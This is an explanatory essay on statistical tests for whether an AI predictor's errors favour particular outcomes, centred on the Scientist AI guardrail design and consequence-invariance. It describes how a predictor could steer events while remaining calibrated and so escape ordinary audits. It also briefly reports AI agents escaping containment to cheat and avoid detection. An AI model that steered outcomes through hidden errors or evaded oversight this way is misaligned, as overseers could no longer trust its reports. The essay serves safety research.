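# Testing whether a predictor's errors are random or favour particular outcomes

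## Predictors, correct probabilities and kinds of error

A probability predictor takes a yes-or-no question about the world and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the answer is yes. Weather services use predictors to forecast rain, and banks use them to forecast loan defaults. Some designs would take almost any question. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that develops AI, gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on the first day of 2030 and getting the answer 0.05.

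People act on predictions, so a predictor's errors affect what happens. Usually these effects don't favour any particular outcome. But if, over thousands of questions, the errors tended to favour answers that made one particular event more likely, the predictor would be steering events while appearing only to describe them. Testers can use statistics to look for this tendency if they have a standard to measure the errors against.

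A carrier might screen its cargo with a predictor that estimates the probability that each proposed shipment will cause harm. The carrier releases shipments with estimates under 10% and holds the rest. Two suppliers, A and B, sell similar goods to the same customers, so whenever the carrier holds a shipment from one, the other gains business.

### The correct probability

What number should the predictor return? It cannot be 1 for every shipment that later does harm and 0 for every other, since nobody could know that in advance. Bayesian statistics offers a workable standard: the probability that follows from the evidence available at the time. The calculation starts with a set of theories and a prior, which is the weight each theory has before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each weight by the likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing that evidence if the theory were true, and then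 rescales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the Bayesian posterior. To answer a question, one averages the answers of all the theories, using the posterior weights:

P(harm | evidence) = sum over theories of P(harm | theory) × P(theory | evidence)

Say supplier A wants to ship a drum of solvent. The buyer is either a paint factory (prior weight 90%) or a front for an illegal laboratory (10%). The buyer insists on paying cash, which 5% of factories and 45% of fronts would do. The products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so each theory now has a weight of 50%. If the chance of harm is 2% with a factory and 20% with a front, the correct probability of harm is 11%, and the carrier should hold the drum.

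Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the averaging matters for safety. A system that settled on the factory theory, even though the laboratory theory is now just as probable, would report 2% and be badly overconfident. Their prior favours short theories because each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

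An error is the predictor's answer minus the correct probability. If the correct probability for the drum is 11% and the predictor returns 9%, the error is −2 percentage points, and the carrier releases a shipment it should have held. If the predictor returns 11%, there is no error, even if the drum arrives without incident. The correct probability can itself be a poor guide to the world when the evidence is thin or the prior is bad, but that is a separate problem from the predictor's error.

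For small probabilities, it often makes more sense to measure errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Moving from 1% to 2% doubles the probability and shifts the log-odds by about 0.70, while moving from 50% to 51% shifts them by only 0.04.

Calibration is a looser standard. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. If 4% of shipments cause harm, a predictor that gives every shipment a 4% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the carrier tell which shipments are riskier.

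### Why a trained network misses the target

The sum takes a minute with two theories, but nobody can finish it for realistic questions. Bengio and his co-authors use the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but to work back from wet grass to rain, you have to consider every other kind of weather, sprinklers, and whatever else the question left out. The number of combinations grows exponentially. Their remedy is amortized inference, in which developers do most of the computing once, by training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and then get each answer quickly.

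Using a neural network to estimate the posterior introduces approximation error, which has several sources. The network may be too small to represent the posterior exactly. It learns from a finite number of examples, and training may stop at weights that are not the best available. Computing time is also limited when the network answers, though sampling and weighing explanations before settling on a probability can help.

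Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied networks that learn from synthetic tables of data, generated from a prior that the researchers choose. For a simple enough prior, they used slow random sampling to closely approximate the posterior, and the networks matched this approximation very well. The remaining differences occurred on a small share of the inputs.

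The team then trained several copies of the same network, each from a different random start and on different data. More training data reduced the error due to finite data at about the expected rate, in proportion to one over the number of datasets, but the copies still disagreed. Past roughly 10,000 datasets, the share of predictions on which two copies chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Making the networks six times larger reduced that share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

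The remaining error seems to concentrate on inputs that are rare in training. The likely reason, given in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), is that such rare inputs barely affect the training score, so the network never converges on them.

However, comparing copies can't detect error that all the copies share. Hülskamp and colleagues split the average error into this shared part and a part that differs between copies, which averaging the copies' answers removes. Detecting the shared part requires a reference answer from outside. The networks were also small and answered questions about tables. A predictor for arbitrary English statements has a much harder job, and its posterior isn't available for comparison, so we should expect larger errors that are harder to measure.

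### The Scientist AI proposal

The worry about errors that favour an outcome comes largely from the research programme of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without pursuing goals. Developers of today's leading models first train them to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his colleagues argue that both steps can give models goals nobody specified. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

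*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. Before training, a processing step rewrites most source text as a record that somebody made a claim, so the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Training then pushes the predictor toward a single target, the Bayesian posterior given a fixed body of data. No part of the training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the predictor gives an answer. A predictor with no stake in the outcomes of its answers is called "disinterested".

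*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a stake would look like in a system that only outputs numbers. A system that learns to sort items into classes by fitting the data has no preference among the classes, but it acquires one if its designers count one class double in training.

One of the predictor's main intended uses is as a guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action leads to harm, and separate code blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The predictor's own answers go through the same check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

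A predictor in that position has influence even though it never acts. The 2025 proposal requires every question to have exactly one correct probability, because a predictor could steer outcomes by choosing among several equally correct answers. (Questions that assume something impossible break this rule, since their correct probability becomes zero divided by zero, and the designers want to exclude them.) If training left the predictor with a hidden preference, that preference would therefore have to show up in its errors. Bengio and colleagues make the same point in 2026 about a malicious process hidden in the network's weights, which could do harm only by moving safety-critical answers away from the posterior. They also offer a theorem meant to show that training is unlikely to produce errors coordinated enough to cause serious harm.

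The argument is sound but has two gaps, both of which the 2026 paper acknowledges. First, someone might rig the data or the prior so that the posterior leads to harm, and then even a predictor with no errors would do damage. Second, some predictions are self-fulfilling: a published forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a reassuring forecast can also come true. When several answers would each be consistent with their own effects, the design has code outside the predictor choose among them, under rules that people can audit.

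As of November 2026, the system was still under construction. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes, among other things. Since honest mistakes are certain to occur, anyone checking a finished predictor would have to distinguish them from errors that favour particular outcomes.

### Random, structured and outcome-directed errors

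Back at the carrier, the predictor might go wrong in three different ways.

A predictor's errors might be random. For example, it might overstate the risk of a crate of batteries by two points and understate the risk of a pallet of paint by one, and no one could have predicted the direction of either error from the cargo, the supplier or the consequences. "Random" describes the pattern of errors across different questions. The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it would answer a repeated question the same way, with the same error.

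A predictor's errors might be structured. For example, it might overstate the risk to refrigerated cargo by three points because such cargo was rare in its training data. Someone who knows the cargo is refrigerated can predict this error, but the error is unrelated to the effects of the predictor's answer.

Or they might amount to an outcome-directed distortion, in which the sign of the error depends on which answer would make some later outcome more likely. If the outcome is that A wins the market, the estimates run low where releasing the shipment would help A and high where holding it would. An exact definition takes more care, but the average errors, in percentage points, already look quite different:

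| Kind of error | A, dry | A, refrigerated | B, dry | B, refrigerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Outcome-directed | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A pattern in the errors is not necessarily a sign of a hidden goal. Suppose 80% of B's shipments need refrigeration and only 20% of A's do. With the structured errors in the table, the predictor overstates B's risks by 2.4 points on average and A's by 0.6. B loses more business than it should, A profits, and an auditor who looked only at the two averages might well conclude that the predictor favours A. The difference disappears when A's refrigerated shipments are compared with B's refrigerated shipments.

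The opposite mistake, missing directed errors, is just as possible. If A and B ship equally often, the directed errors in the table cancel, and the overall average error is zero. The predictor can even look perfectly calibrated. If half of the shipments with an estimate of 8% come from each supplier, and the correct probabilities are 9% for A's and 7% for B's, then about 8% of these shipments cause harm, matching the estimate.

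The bottom row of the table also does not prove direction by itself, because the network may only have picked up an association between B's name and trouble, perhaps from old news stories. The two explanations lead to different estimates when the usual stakes do not hold, for instance when a shipment from B contains parts that A's own factory needs. An error tied to B's name would still push the estimate up, while a distortion that served A would push it down.

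### The vocabulary of testing

A null hypothesis is the default explanation, which a statistical test rejects only if the data make it hard to believe. Here the null hypothesis is that the errors do not depend on which outcome they would help bring about. This hypothesis allows the errors to be structured rather than random.

Suppose the auditor has the correct probabilities for 20 shipments and raises the alarm if 15 or more of the errors helped A. An alarm is a false positive if the errors are not directed at an outcome. The false positive rate is about 2% if each error is independent and equally likely to help either supplier, but it can be much higher if those assumptions fail. For example, if 16 of the 20 happen to be refrigerated shipments from B, the three-point overstatement alone will set off the alarm.

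Power is the probability that a test detects a distortion of a given size. Suppose the errors behave like coin tosses, except that a distortion gives each one an 80% chance of helping A. The auditor's test would detect it about four times in five. If each error had a 60% chance of helping A, the test would detect the distortion only one time in eight.

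## What it means for errors to favour an outcome

The carrier's auditor suspects that the predictor's errors help A win the market. To check this, the auditor needs to know the error for each shipment and work out which direction of error would help A. Usually that is a low estimate for A's goods and a high one for B's.

The stakes sign, s, gives this direction. It is +1 if a higher answer makes the outcome under test more likely and −1 if a lower answer does, so it is usually −1 for A's shipments and +1 for B's. The sign depends on the answer's consequences, not on which supplier is shipping. For example, s is −1 when B ships parts that A's factory is waiting for, because a lower estimate then helps A.

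### The direction statistic

A simple model splits each error into three parts:

error = structured part + δ × s + noise

The structured part covers patterns such as the three extra points on refrigerated cargo. The directed distortion, δ (delta), is how far the predictor shifts its answers in the direction that helps the outcome. If δ is one percentage point, A's estimates are a point too low and B's are a point too high. A negative δ means the errors work against A. Noise is the remaining error, which averages zero and is unrelated to s.

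The direction statistic, T, multiplies each error by its stakes sign and takes the average:

T = average of (s × error)

Since s × s is always 1, putting the model into this formula gives

T = average of (s × structured part) + δ + average of (s × noise)

The noise term shrinks toward zero as the auditor adds questions, at a rate that the sampling theory of T gives exactly. The structured term disappears only if the structured errors are unrelated to the stakes. In the earlier example, refrigerated cargo alone gave B an average error of +2.4 points and A an average error of +0.6. If the two ship equally often, T is half of 2.4 minus half of 0.6, or 0.9 points, even though δ is zero. Comparing the suppliers within each type of cargo, with equal weight for each supplier, removes this false signal. A more dependable remedy is to ask the same question again with the stakes reversed, so that each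 structured error is added once and subtracted once, and cancels out.

For some outcomes, s is the same for every shipment, which leaves no groups to compare. Suppose the outcome is that the carrier's warehouse fills up. Every high estimate helps, so s is always +1 and T is just the average error. A predictor that favoured a full warehouse would get the same T as one that overstated every risk regardless of the outcome.

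The model also simplifies by adding the same δ to every answer. This can't hold on the probability scale, where a 1% risk cannot fall by five points, but it can on the log-odds scale. A log-odds shift of 0.25 takes a 30% estimate down to 25% or up to about 35.5%, and a 1% estimate down to 0.78% or up to 1.28%. Even on this scale, δ is an average. A predictor that moved only one answer in fifty, by five percentage points each time, would have an average distortion of a tenth of a point, but those few answers might decide who wins.

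### Two predictors with the same scores

The following example shows why the usual measures of forecasting quality are not enough. Another carrier, which handles riskier goods, releases any shipment whose estimated probability of harm is under 30%. Half of its shipments come from A and half from B, and the correct probability is exactly 30% for each shipment. Inspectors later open every crate, including those the carrier held, and record whether it would have done harm.

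The carrier tries out two predictors, each of which errs by 0.05 on every shipment. The noisy predictor errs up or down at random, while the slanted predictor always errs down for A and up for B. The carrier releases about half of each supplier's goods when it uses the noisy predictor, but all of A's goods and none of B's when it uses the slanted one.

| | Noisy predictor | Slanted predictor |
|---|---|---|
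| Answers for A's shipments | 0.25 or 0.35 at random | 0.25 |
| Answers for B's shipments | 0.25 or 0.35 at random | 0.35 |
| Average squared error against results | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| Harm among shipments given 0.25 | 30% | 30% |
| Harm among shipments given 0.35 | 30% | 30% |
| T, for the outcome "A wins" | about 0 | 0.05 |

The squared error is the squared difference between each answer and the result, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A predictor that always returned 0.30 would have an average squared error of 0.21, because nobody can foresee which crates are dangerous. Being off by 0.05 in either direction adds 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The two predictors also have the same calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency of harm against the stated probability, so they are miscalibrated in exactly the same way.

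Any score that uses only answers and results would be the same for both predictors, because it depends only on how often each combination of answer and result occurs. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based the evaluation of forecasts on these frequencies, which form the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. For both predictors, 15% of shipments get an answer of 0.25 and would do harm, 35% get 0.25 and would not, and the same two percentages apply to 0.35.

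T differs because it also uses the stakes. For the noisy predictor, s × error is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, so T's typical distance from zero over 100 shipments is 0.05/√100 = 0.005, which is called the standard error. For the slanted predictor, s × error is always +0.05, so T is 0.05, ten standard errors from zero.

### What group comparisons can miss

An auditor who knows which supplier sent each crate could also draw a separate calibration curve for each supplier. The slanted predictor gives all of A's shipments a 25% chance of doing harm and all of B's 35%, but 30% of both would do harm, so the slant would show in the separate curves. Gaps like this also occur without any purpose behind them. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), among people to whom one model gave a 1% risk of diabetes, the observed rate was about 0.5% for White individuals and 1.6% for Asian individuals.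 Doctors who relied on the model would screen too many White patients and too few Asian ones. The gap probably arose because the model left out group membership, since developers can usually correct such gaps by including it as a risk factor. The same work describes recidivism scores that ignore gender and therefore overstate the risk for women and understate it for men.

Estimates with no calibration gap can also be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a bank that estimates the risk of default from an applicant's zip code and ignores everything else it knows. The estimates can be calibrated, yet well-qualified applicants from poor neighbourhoods get no loans, which is how redlining worked. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes how an official could favour white defendants in pretrial decisions by throwing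 away the information that distinguishes risky white defendants from safe ones. Every white defendant would then get an average score below the threshold for detention. The paper adds that there is no evidence of organisations doing this on purpose when they build risk scores.

The trick would work at the first carrier, which releases shipments with estimates under 10%. Suppose the correct probability is 4% for half of B's shipments and 16% for the other half. A predictor that returns 10% for all of them is perfectly calibrated for B, but the carrier then holds them all, including the half it should have released. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) concludes that nobody can identify such manipulation from the scores and outcomes alone.

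In its plain form, T also misses the distortion. The errors are +6 points on B's safe shipments and −6 on the risky ones, and s is +1 for both, so the average is zero. But the −6 errors don't change the carrier's decisions, since it would have held the risky shipments anyway. If the auditor restricts T to shipments with a correct probability under 10%, all of B's errors in the sample are +6 and T detects the distortion. This only works because the auditor knows the correct probabilities. The 2017 paper recommends inspecting the algorithm itself and not just its decisions.

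How much a tester can learn therefore depends on access to the predictor. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) distinguishes four levels: the tester sees nothing of the predictor, sees its answers on sampled cases, can ask for its answer on any case, or can read its code. At each level, a predictor passes if the tester cannot tell real results from results simulated with the predictor's probabilities. Passing would be reassuring, but the tester can learn little from a failure about the direction of the errors. The noisy and slanted predictors would both fail once the tester saw their answers, because 30% of the crates given a 25% chance of being harmful are harmful. Reversing the stakes requires at least the third level of access, because the tester has to put new questions to the predictor.

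Developers may also introduce a positive δ openly. Since some approximation error is unavoidable, they must choose which errors to accept. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues for judging an approximation by the expected utility of the decisions it leads to, and relates this to loss-calibrated inference, a family of methods that openly tailor the approximation to a chosen utility function. A carrier that fears accidents more than delays could order a predictor tuned this way, and its estimates would run high. An auditor testing for the outcome "fewer dangerous shipments get through" would find a positive T, as the carrier intended. The Scientist AI design does not allow this. Its developers want the predictor's estimates to stay neutral and any extra caution to be added in the guardrail's threshold, where people can see it.

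### Neutrality as a symmetry

The auditor has to name an outcome to calculate T. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of symmetry, which may offer a way to define a neutral predictor without naming an outcome. In their account, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another when everything else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A neutral predictor would not break these symmetries.

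An older version of the idea concerns oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. Their example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a stock market oracle that investors trust completely. Shares rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall, so either prediction would be accurate. Training on historical data doesn't determine which one it makes, because the data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction changed the result. Rubi and Johannes add that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable, an outcome most auditors would not think to list.

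LawZero gives a more everyday example of a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays for Brazil and loses on purpose. It says that a system "cares" about consequences, in a minimal sense, if they influence its outputs in any way. Taken literally, this definition would count too much as caring. If someone asks the predictor what will happen if a forecast of a bank run gets out, a good answer has to depend on the consequences. A definition needs to exclude choosing an answer for its effects, while still allowing the predictor to forecast effects when asked.

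The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does this with what it calls consequence shuffling. Picture every possible world as a complete list of facts, past and future. The past includes the training data and anything that could have caused them. The future includes the answers that the predictor releases and everything those answers affect. A shuffle, written σ (sigma), pairs each world with another, subject to two conditions:

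- The past stays the same in every world.
- Any set of worlds has the same prior probability after the shuffle as before it.

Suppose after the predictor has given its answers, the carrier tosses a fair coin to decide whether A or B gets the last free lorry. One shuffle swaps each world where the coin lands heads with the matching world where it lands tails, along with everything that follows from the toss. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the swap would change the probabilities, so it would not count as a shuffle. If a signed contract had already given the lorry to A, no shuffle could move it to B.

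Shuffles are usually more complicated than exchanging "A wins" for "A loses", because they have to preserve the logic of the whole world. But many are guaranteed to exist under the paper's assumption that all future chance comes from fair, independent coin tosses, because reversing the results of any subset of those tosses gives a valid shuffle.

A shuffle also turns each question into a twin. Swapping heads and tails turns "Will A get the lorry?" into "Will B get the lorry?". A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle, it gives the same answer to a question and its twin. In symbols, if Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for y given x, then

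Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The definition extends to training. Every predictor has a shuffled version, which gives each question the answer the original would give to that question's twin. A training objective, the score that training is designed to minimise, is consequence-invariant if it is the same for a predictor and its shuffled version. A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is as likely as the corresponding step between their shuffled versions.

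Rewarding a predictor for what its answers bring about would break this symmetry. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores one better because its answers tend to get A the lorry. Swapping A and B throughout the future should then make the other predictor score better, but invariance requires both scores to stay the same, which is a contradiction. The paper presents this as an informal argument, not a theorem.

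It does prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, and the proof is short. Write D for the training data and P₀ for the prior. The posterior's answer to a twin question is

P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

The data lie in the past, so the shuffle leaves D unchanged. The top of the fraction is therefore the prior probability of "y and x and D" after shuffling, and the bottom is the prior probability of "x and D" after shuffling. Shuffles preserve prior probabilities, so both are the same as before, and the fraction equals

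P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

If the correct probabilities of two twin questions are equal, any difference between the predictor's answers is a difference between its errors. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that A gets the lorry at 54% and, asked separately, the chance that B gets it at 46%. If a higher answer helps A on the first question and a lower answer helps A on the second, T for the pair is half the difference, or 4 points. The auditor can calculate this without knowing the correct probability for either question.

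### The random walk

The paper's main example is a marker that moves along a number line one step at a time, either left or right. Before each step, someone asks the predictor for the probability that the marker will move right. The released answer becomes the actual probability, except that answers below 1/4 count as 1/4 and answers above 3/4 count as 3/4. Every answer between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore self-fulfilling.

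That gives the predictor a lot of control. Suppose it answers 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 at +5 itself. In the long run, the marker spends about 93% of its time within two steps of +5. Comparing the answers with the results would show perfect calibration. The pull toward +5 can be detected only by comparing the answers with a reference that does not depend on what the predictor will release, which here is 1/2 for every step.

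Consequence-invariance rules this strategy out. The relevant shuffle is a mirror that exchanges right and left by flipping all the future coin tosses and all the digits of the released answers, which are in binary. A step right from position z becomes a step left from −z. An invariant predictor must give these two steps the same probability. If b(z) is the bias toward the right at position z, meaning the answer minus 1/2, it follows that

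b(−z) = −b(z)

Mathematicians call such a function odd. A predictor steering toward +5 has a bias of +1/4 at position 3 and also at −3, where the equation requires −1/4. It also pushes the marker to the right at position 0, where an odd function must be zero. So steering toward +5 from everywhere on the line breaks the symmetry. An invariant predictor could pull the marker toward +5 on the right half of the line, but only if it pulled equally hard toward −5 on the left half.

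The mirror shuffle cannot exclude steering toward 0, where the predictor has an odd bias that pushes left from every positive position and right from every negative one. Mirroring leaves 0 unchanged, so there is no second target to compare it with. More generally, protection against steering toward an event depends on how many shuffles turn it into a different, incompatible event that the predictor can be asked about. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

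Extra randomness can prevent an invariant predictor from settling the marker at any chosen position, including 0. In one variant, the positions form a ring, and once the predictor is in use, a random draw shifts the marker to a new starting point, with every point equally likely. Shuffles can now turn any position into any other, so an invariant predictor has to give the same answer everywhere on the ring. If these rotations were the only shuffles, the predictor could still push the marker steadily clockwise.

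### Why invariance is hard to test

The mirror argument also depends on the prior. It works because the prior assigns equal probability to every set of answers the predictor might release, so flipping their digits changes no probabilities. If the prior were instead certain that the predictor would steer toward +5, the posterior would forecast exactly that. The steering answers would then be correct and count as consequence-invariant, even though they favour +5. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies has to be sensitive to the prior.

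They describe invariance as a specification and say that it is not a practical black-box test, meaning one that uses only the predictor's answers. Showing that a predictor violates it requires a specific shuffle that moves the events in question. Such a shuffle is easy to find for a coin or a number line. In the market for solvents and batteries, A and B differ in their customers, prices and records, so nobody is likely to find a shuffle that swaps their fortunes and leaves every prior probability unchanged.

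Passing would not prove much either. A predictor that returned 4% for every question would satisfy the definition perfectly.

A predictor can also violate the definition without favouring an outcome, because any asymmetric error breaks the equality. If the predictor gave heads 51% and tails 49% because "heads" came up more often in its training text, it would violate the definition without favouring anything that follows from the toss. A network with random starting weights will almost certainly violate it too, purely by chance. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only the objective and the training process to be invariant, not the trained predictor. They concede that this is also hard to certify from outside, but they expect that developers can build an objective that has the property by definition. Under such training, the predictor's errors would still be asymmetric in many small ways,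 and a few of those asymmetries would happen to help A.

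## How likely undirected errors are to line up by chance

Suppose a predictor makes 10,000 errors, each as likely to help A as B and independent of the rest. At least 51% of the errors will help A in about 2.3% of such predictors, at least 55% in about one in 10²³, and all 10,000 in one in 10³⁰¹⁰. A large tilt therefore needs some explanation other than chance, which can plausibly produce only a slight one.

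Bengio and colleagues' safety case relies on undirected errors rarely lining up to strongly favour one outcome. They consider only harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause, so the predictor would normally have to understate the danger many times, in ways that fit together. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and winning takes about 100 such moves, the chance that a player moving at random finds them all is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

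Go programs win because their developers train them to win. The analogy therefore supports Bengio's conclusion only if nothing in training selects for the harmful pattern, which is why his design requires consequence-invariant training. Without it, a predictor scored on its errors after release could reduce those errors by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

### The theorem

The 2026 paper turns this idea into a theorem. The designers specify a harmful event, H, and use the exact posterior to calculate its probability when the predictor answers questions behind its guardrail and when the system never answers anything. A predictor is "dangerous" if answering raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe. With a limit of 0.69, a predictor is dangerous if it more than doubles the odds of H. The definition depends only on the predictor's effects, so it covers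 harm from an unlucky set of flaws as well as from a hidden goal.

Here the training loss measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it is zero only if they all match. The theorem divides the range of the loss into narrow intervals of equal width. Predictors whose loss falls in the same interval form a loss band. They are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes in different places.

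Among networks with random starting weights, some fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training can change the fraction, because it doesn't draw evenly from a band. C_bad is a limit on this enrichment: at no step does training multiply the dangerous fraction of any band by more than C_bad. Theorem 5.26 then gives, for every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

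At any step, the predictor is in exactly one band, so the overall probability of danger is an average of the probabilities within the bands, weighted by how likely the predictor is to be in each. Within a band, the probability of danger is at most C_bad times the starting fraction, and the starting fraction is at most R_shell. Every probability in the average is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall probability is too.

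Suppose there are three bands, in which 1, 2 and 5 random networks per million are dangerous, and training multiplies these fractions by at most ten. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 50 in a million, no matter how training moves among the bands.

The algebra is sound, but nobody can yet compute either factor for a real system, and a small R_shell does not by itself show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. If R_shell were 10⁻⁵⁰ and one training run in a hundred still produced a dangerous predictor, C_bad would have to be at least 10⁴⁸. Training routinely finds networks that random weights would almost never produce. Comparing predictors within a band accounts for training's tendency to find accurate networks, but training may also favour some equally accurate networks over others.

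For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as it would be with the exact posterior. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stopped short. It also assumes that the exact posterior would stay within A_safe. That needs checking, because the guardrail evaluates one answer at a time and many small, acceptable risks could add up.

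### How rare the harmful patterns are

The paper illustrates how rare dangerous predictors are with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely damage the health of 100 users, the chatbot has to influence each of them over 100 risky turns, and the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

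Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern, however strongly the errors are correlated. Correlated errors can therefore make R_shell enormously larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ without making the theorem false.

An appendix replaces the coin-tossing picture with a geometric one. A predictor's errors on d questions are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, with the posterior at the origin. If the loss depends only on the distance from the origin, the points within a narrow band of loss approximately form a sphere. Lemma B.5 assumes that every point on this sphere is equally likely and that only m of the dimensions matter for the harm. It then bounds the probability that those m dimensions contain more than a given share of the total squared error.

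Take 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 are harm-relevant, and suppose a dangerous predictor needs at least 5% of its squared error in those 100. The average share is 1%, so it needs five times the usual amount. The bound uses a measure of how different two probabilities are:

D(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

As printed, the lemma gives exp(−5,000 × D(0.05, 0.01)), which is about 10⁻⁹⁰, but the two arguments of D are in the wrong order. The standard bound for this distribution is exp(−5,000 × D(0.01, 0.05)), or exp(−124), which is about 10⁻⁵⁴. The exact probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶, far above the printed bound.

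Both numbers are negligible, so the mistake hardly affects the argument here. The choice of threshold matters much more. If twice the usual share were enough to cause harm, the corrected bound would be about 2 in 10 million.

A real predictor would have to answer far more than 10,000 questions, and Bengio and colleagues expect the extra dimensions to make danger even rarer. That follows if the harmful errors must always make up a fixed share of the total. With a million dimensions and a 5% threshold, the corrected bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰. But if causing harm requires the same 100 errors of the same size, their share shrinks as errors on other questions are added. The threshold then falls to 0.05%, and the bound stays near 10⁻⁵².

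The full bound in the appendix also allows for three things that could make danger more common. There may be many harmful patterns, the random starting weights may favour them, and training may concentrate on them. The dangerous fraction of a band is then at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

Here dΨ measures the rarity of a single pattern and is 124 in the example. N is the number of harmful patterns, K_μ is the effect of the starting weights, and K is the effect of training. According to the paper, ln N and K should grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, which is 100 in the example, and not with the much larger d. If ln N and K were each 25 and K_μ were zero, the bound would still be about 10⁻³². If they were each 100, the exponent would be +76, so the bound would exceed 1 and be uninformative.

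### Errors with a shared cause

Now suppose that a single flaw, present in 1% of trained predictors, produces all 10,000 errors. A predictor that never learned that flattery can be harmful might underestimate the danger of every flattering reply the chatbot makes. The probability of the whole pattern is then 1%. Each individual error still occurs in 1% of predictors, as it did under independence, so measuring the errors one at a time would not reveal the difference. What matters is the number of separate causes:

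| Independent causes, each present in 1% of predictors | Errors from each cause | Probability of all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

A neural network's errors normally share causes, because the network uses the same weights for many answers. If the carrier's predictor overstates the risk of refrigerated cargo, it will overstate the risk of 10,000 refrigerated shipments in a row. Independent errors would almost never line up like that, but a single gap in the training data can make them do so. Most such flaws won't produce the pattern of errors that a particular harm requires. Estimating the danger requires knowing how many flaws training usually leaves and how often one of them matches the pattern for a serious harm.

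Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which the predictor systematically misunderstands some of the language it uses. They agree that a misunderstanding aligned with H would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare within its loss band and that nothing in training favours it. They also expect it to produce contradictions between related statements, which training penalises. This is plausible for a crude misunderstanding, but a predictor could be wrong about flattery without contradicting itself.

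In a discussion of current approaches to AI safety on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

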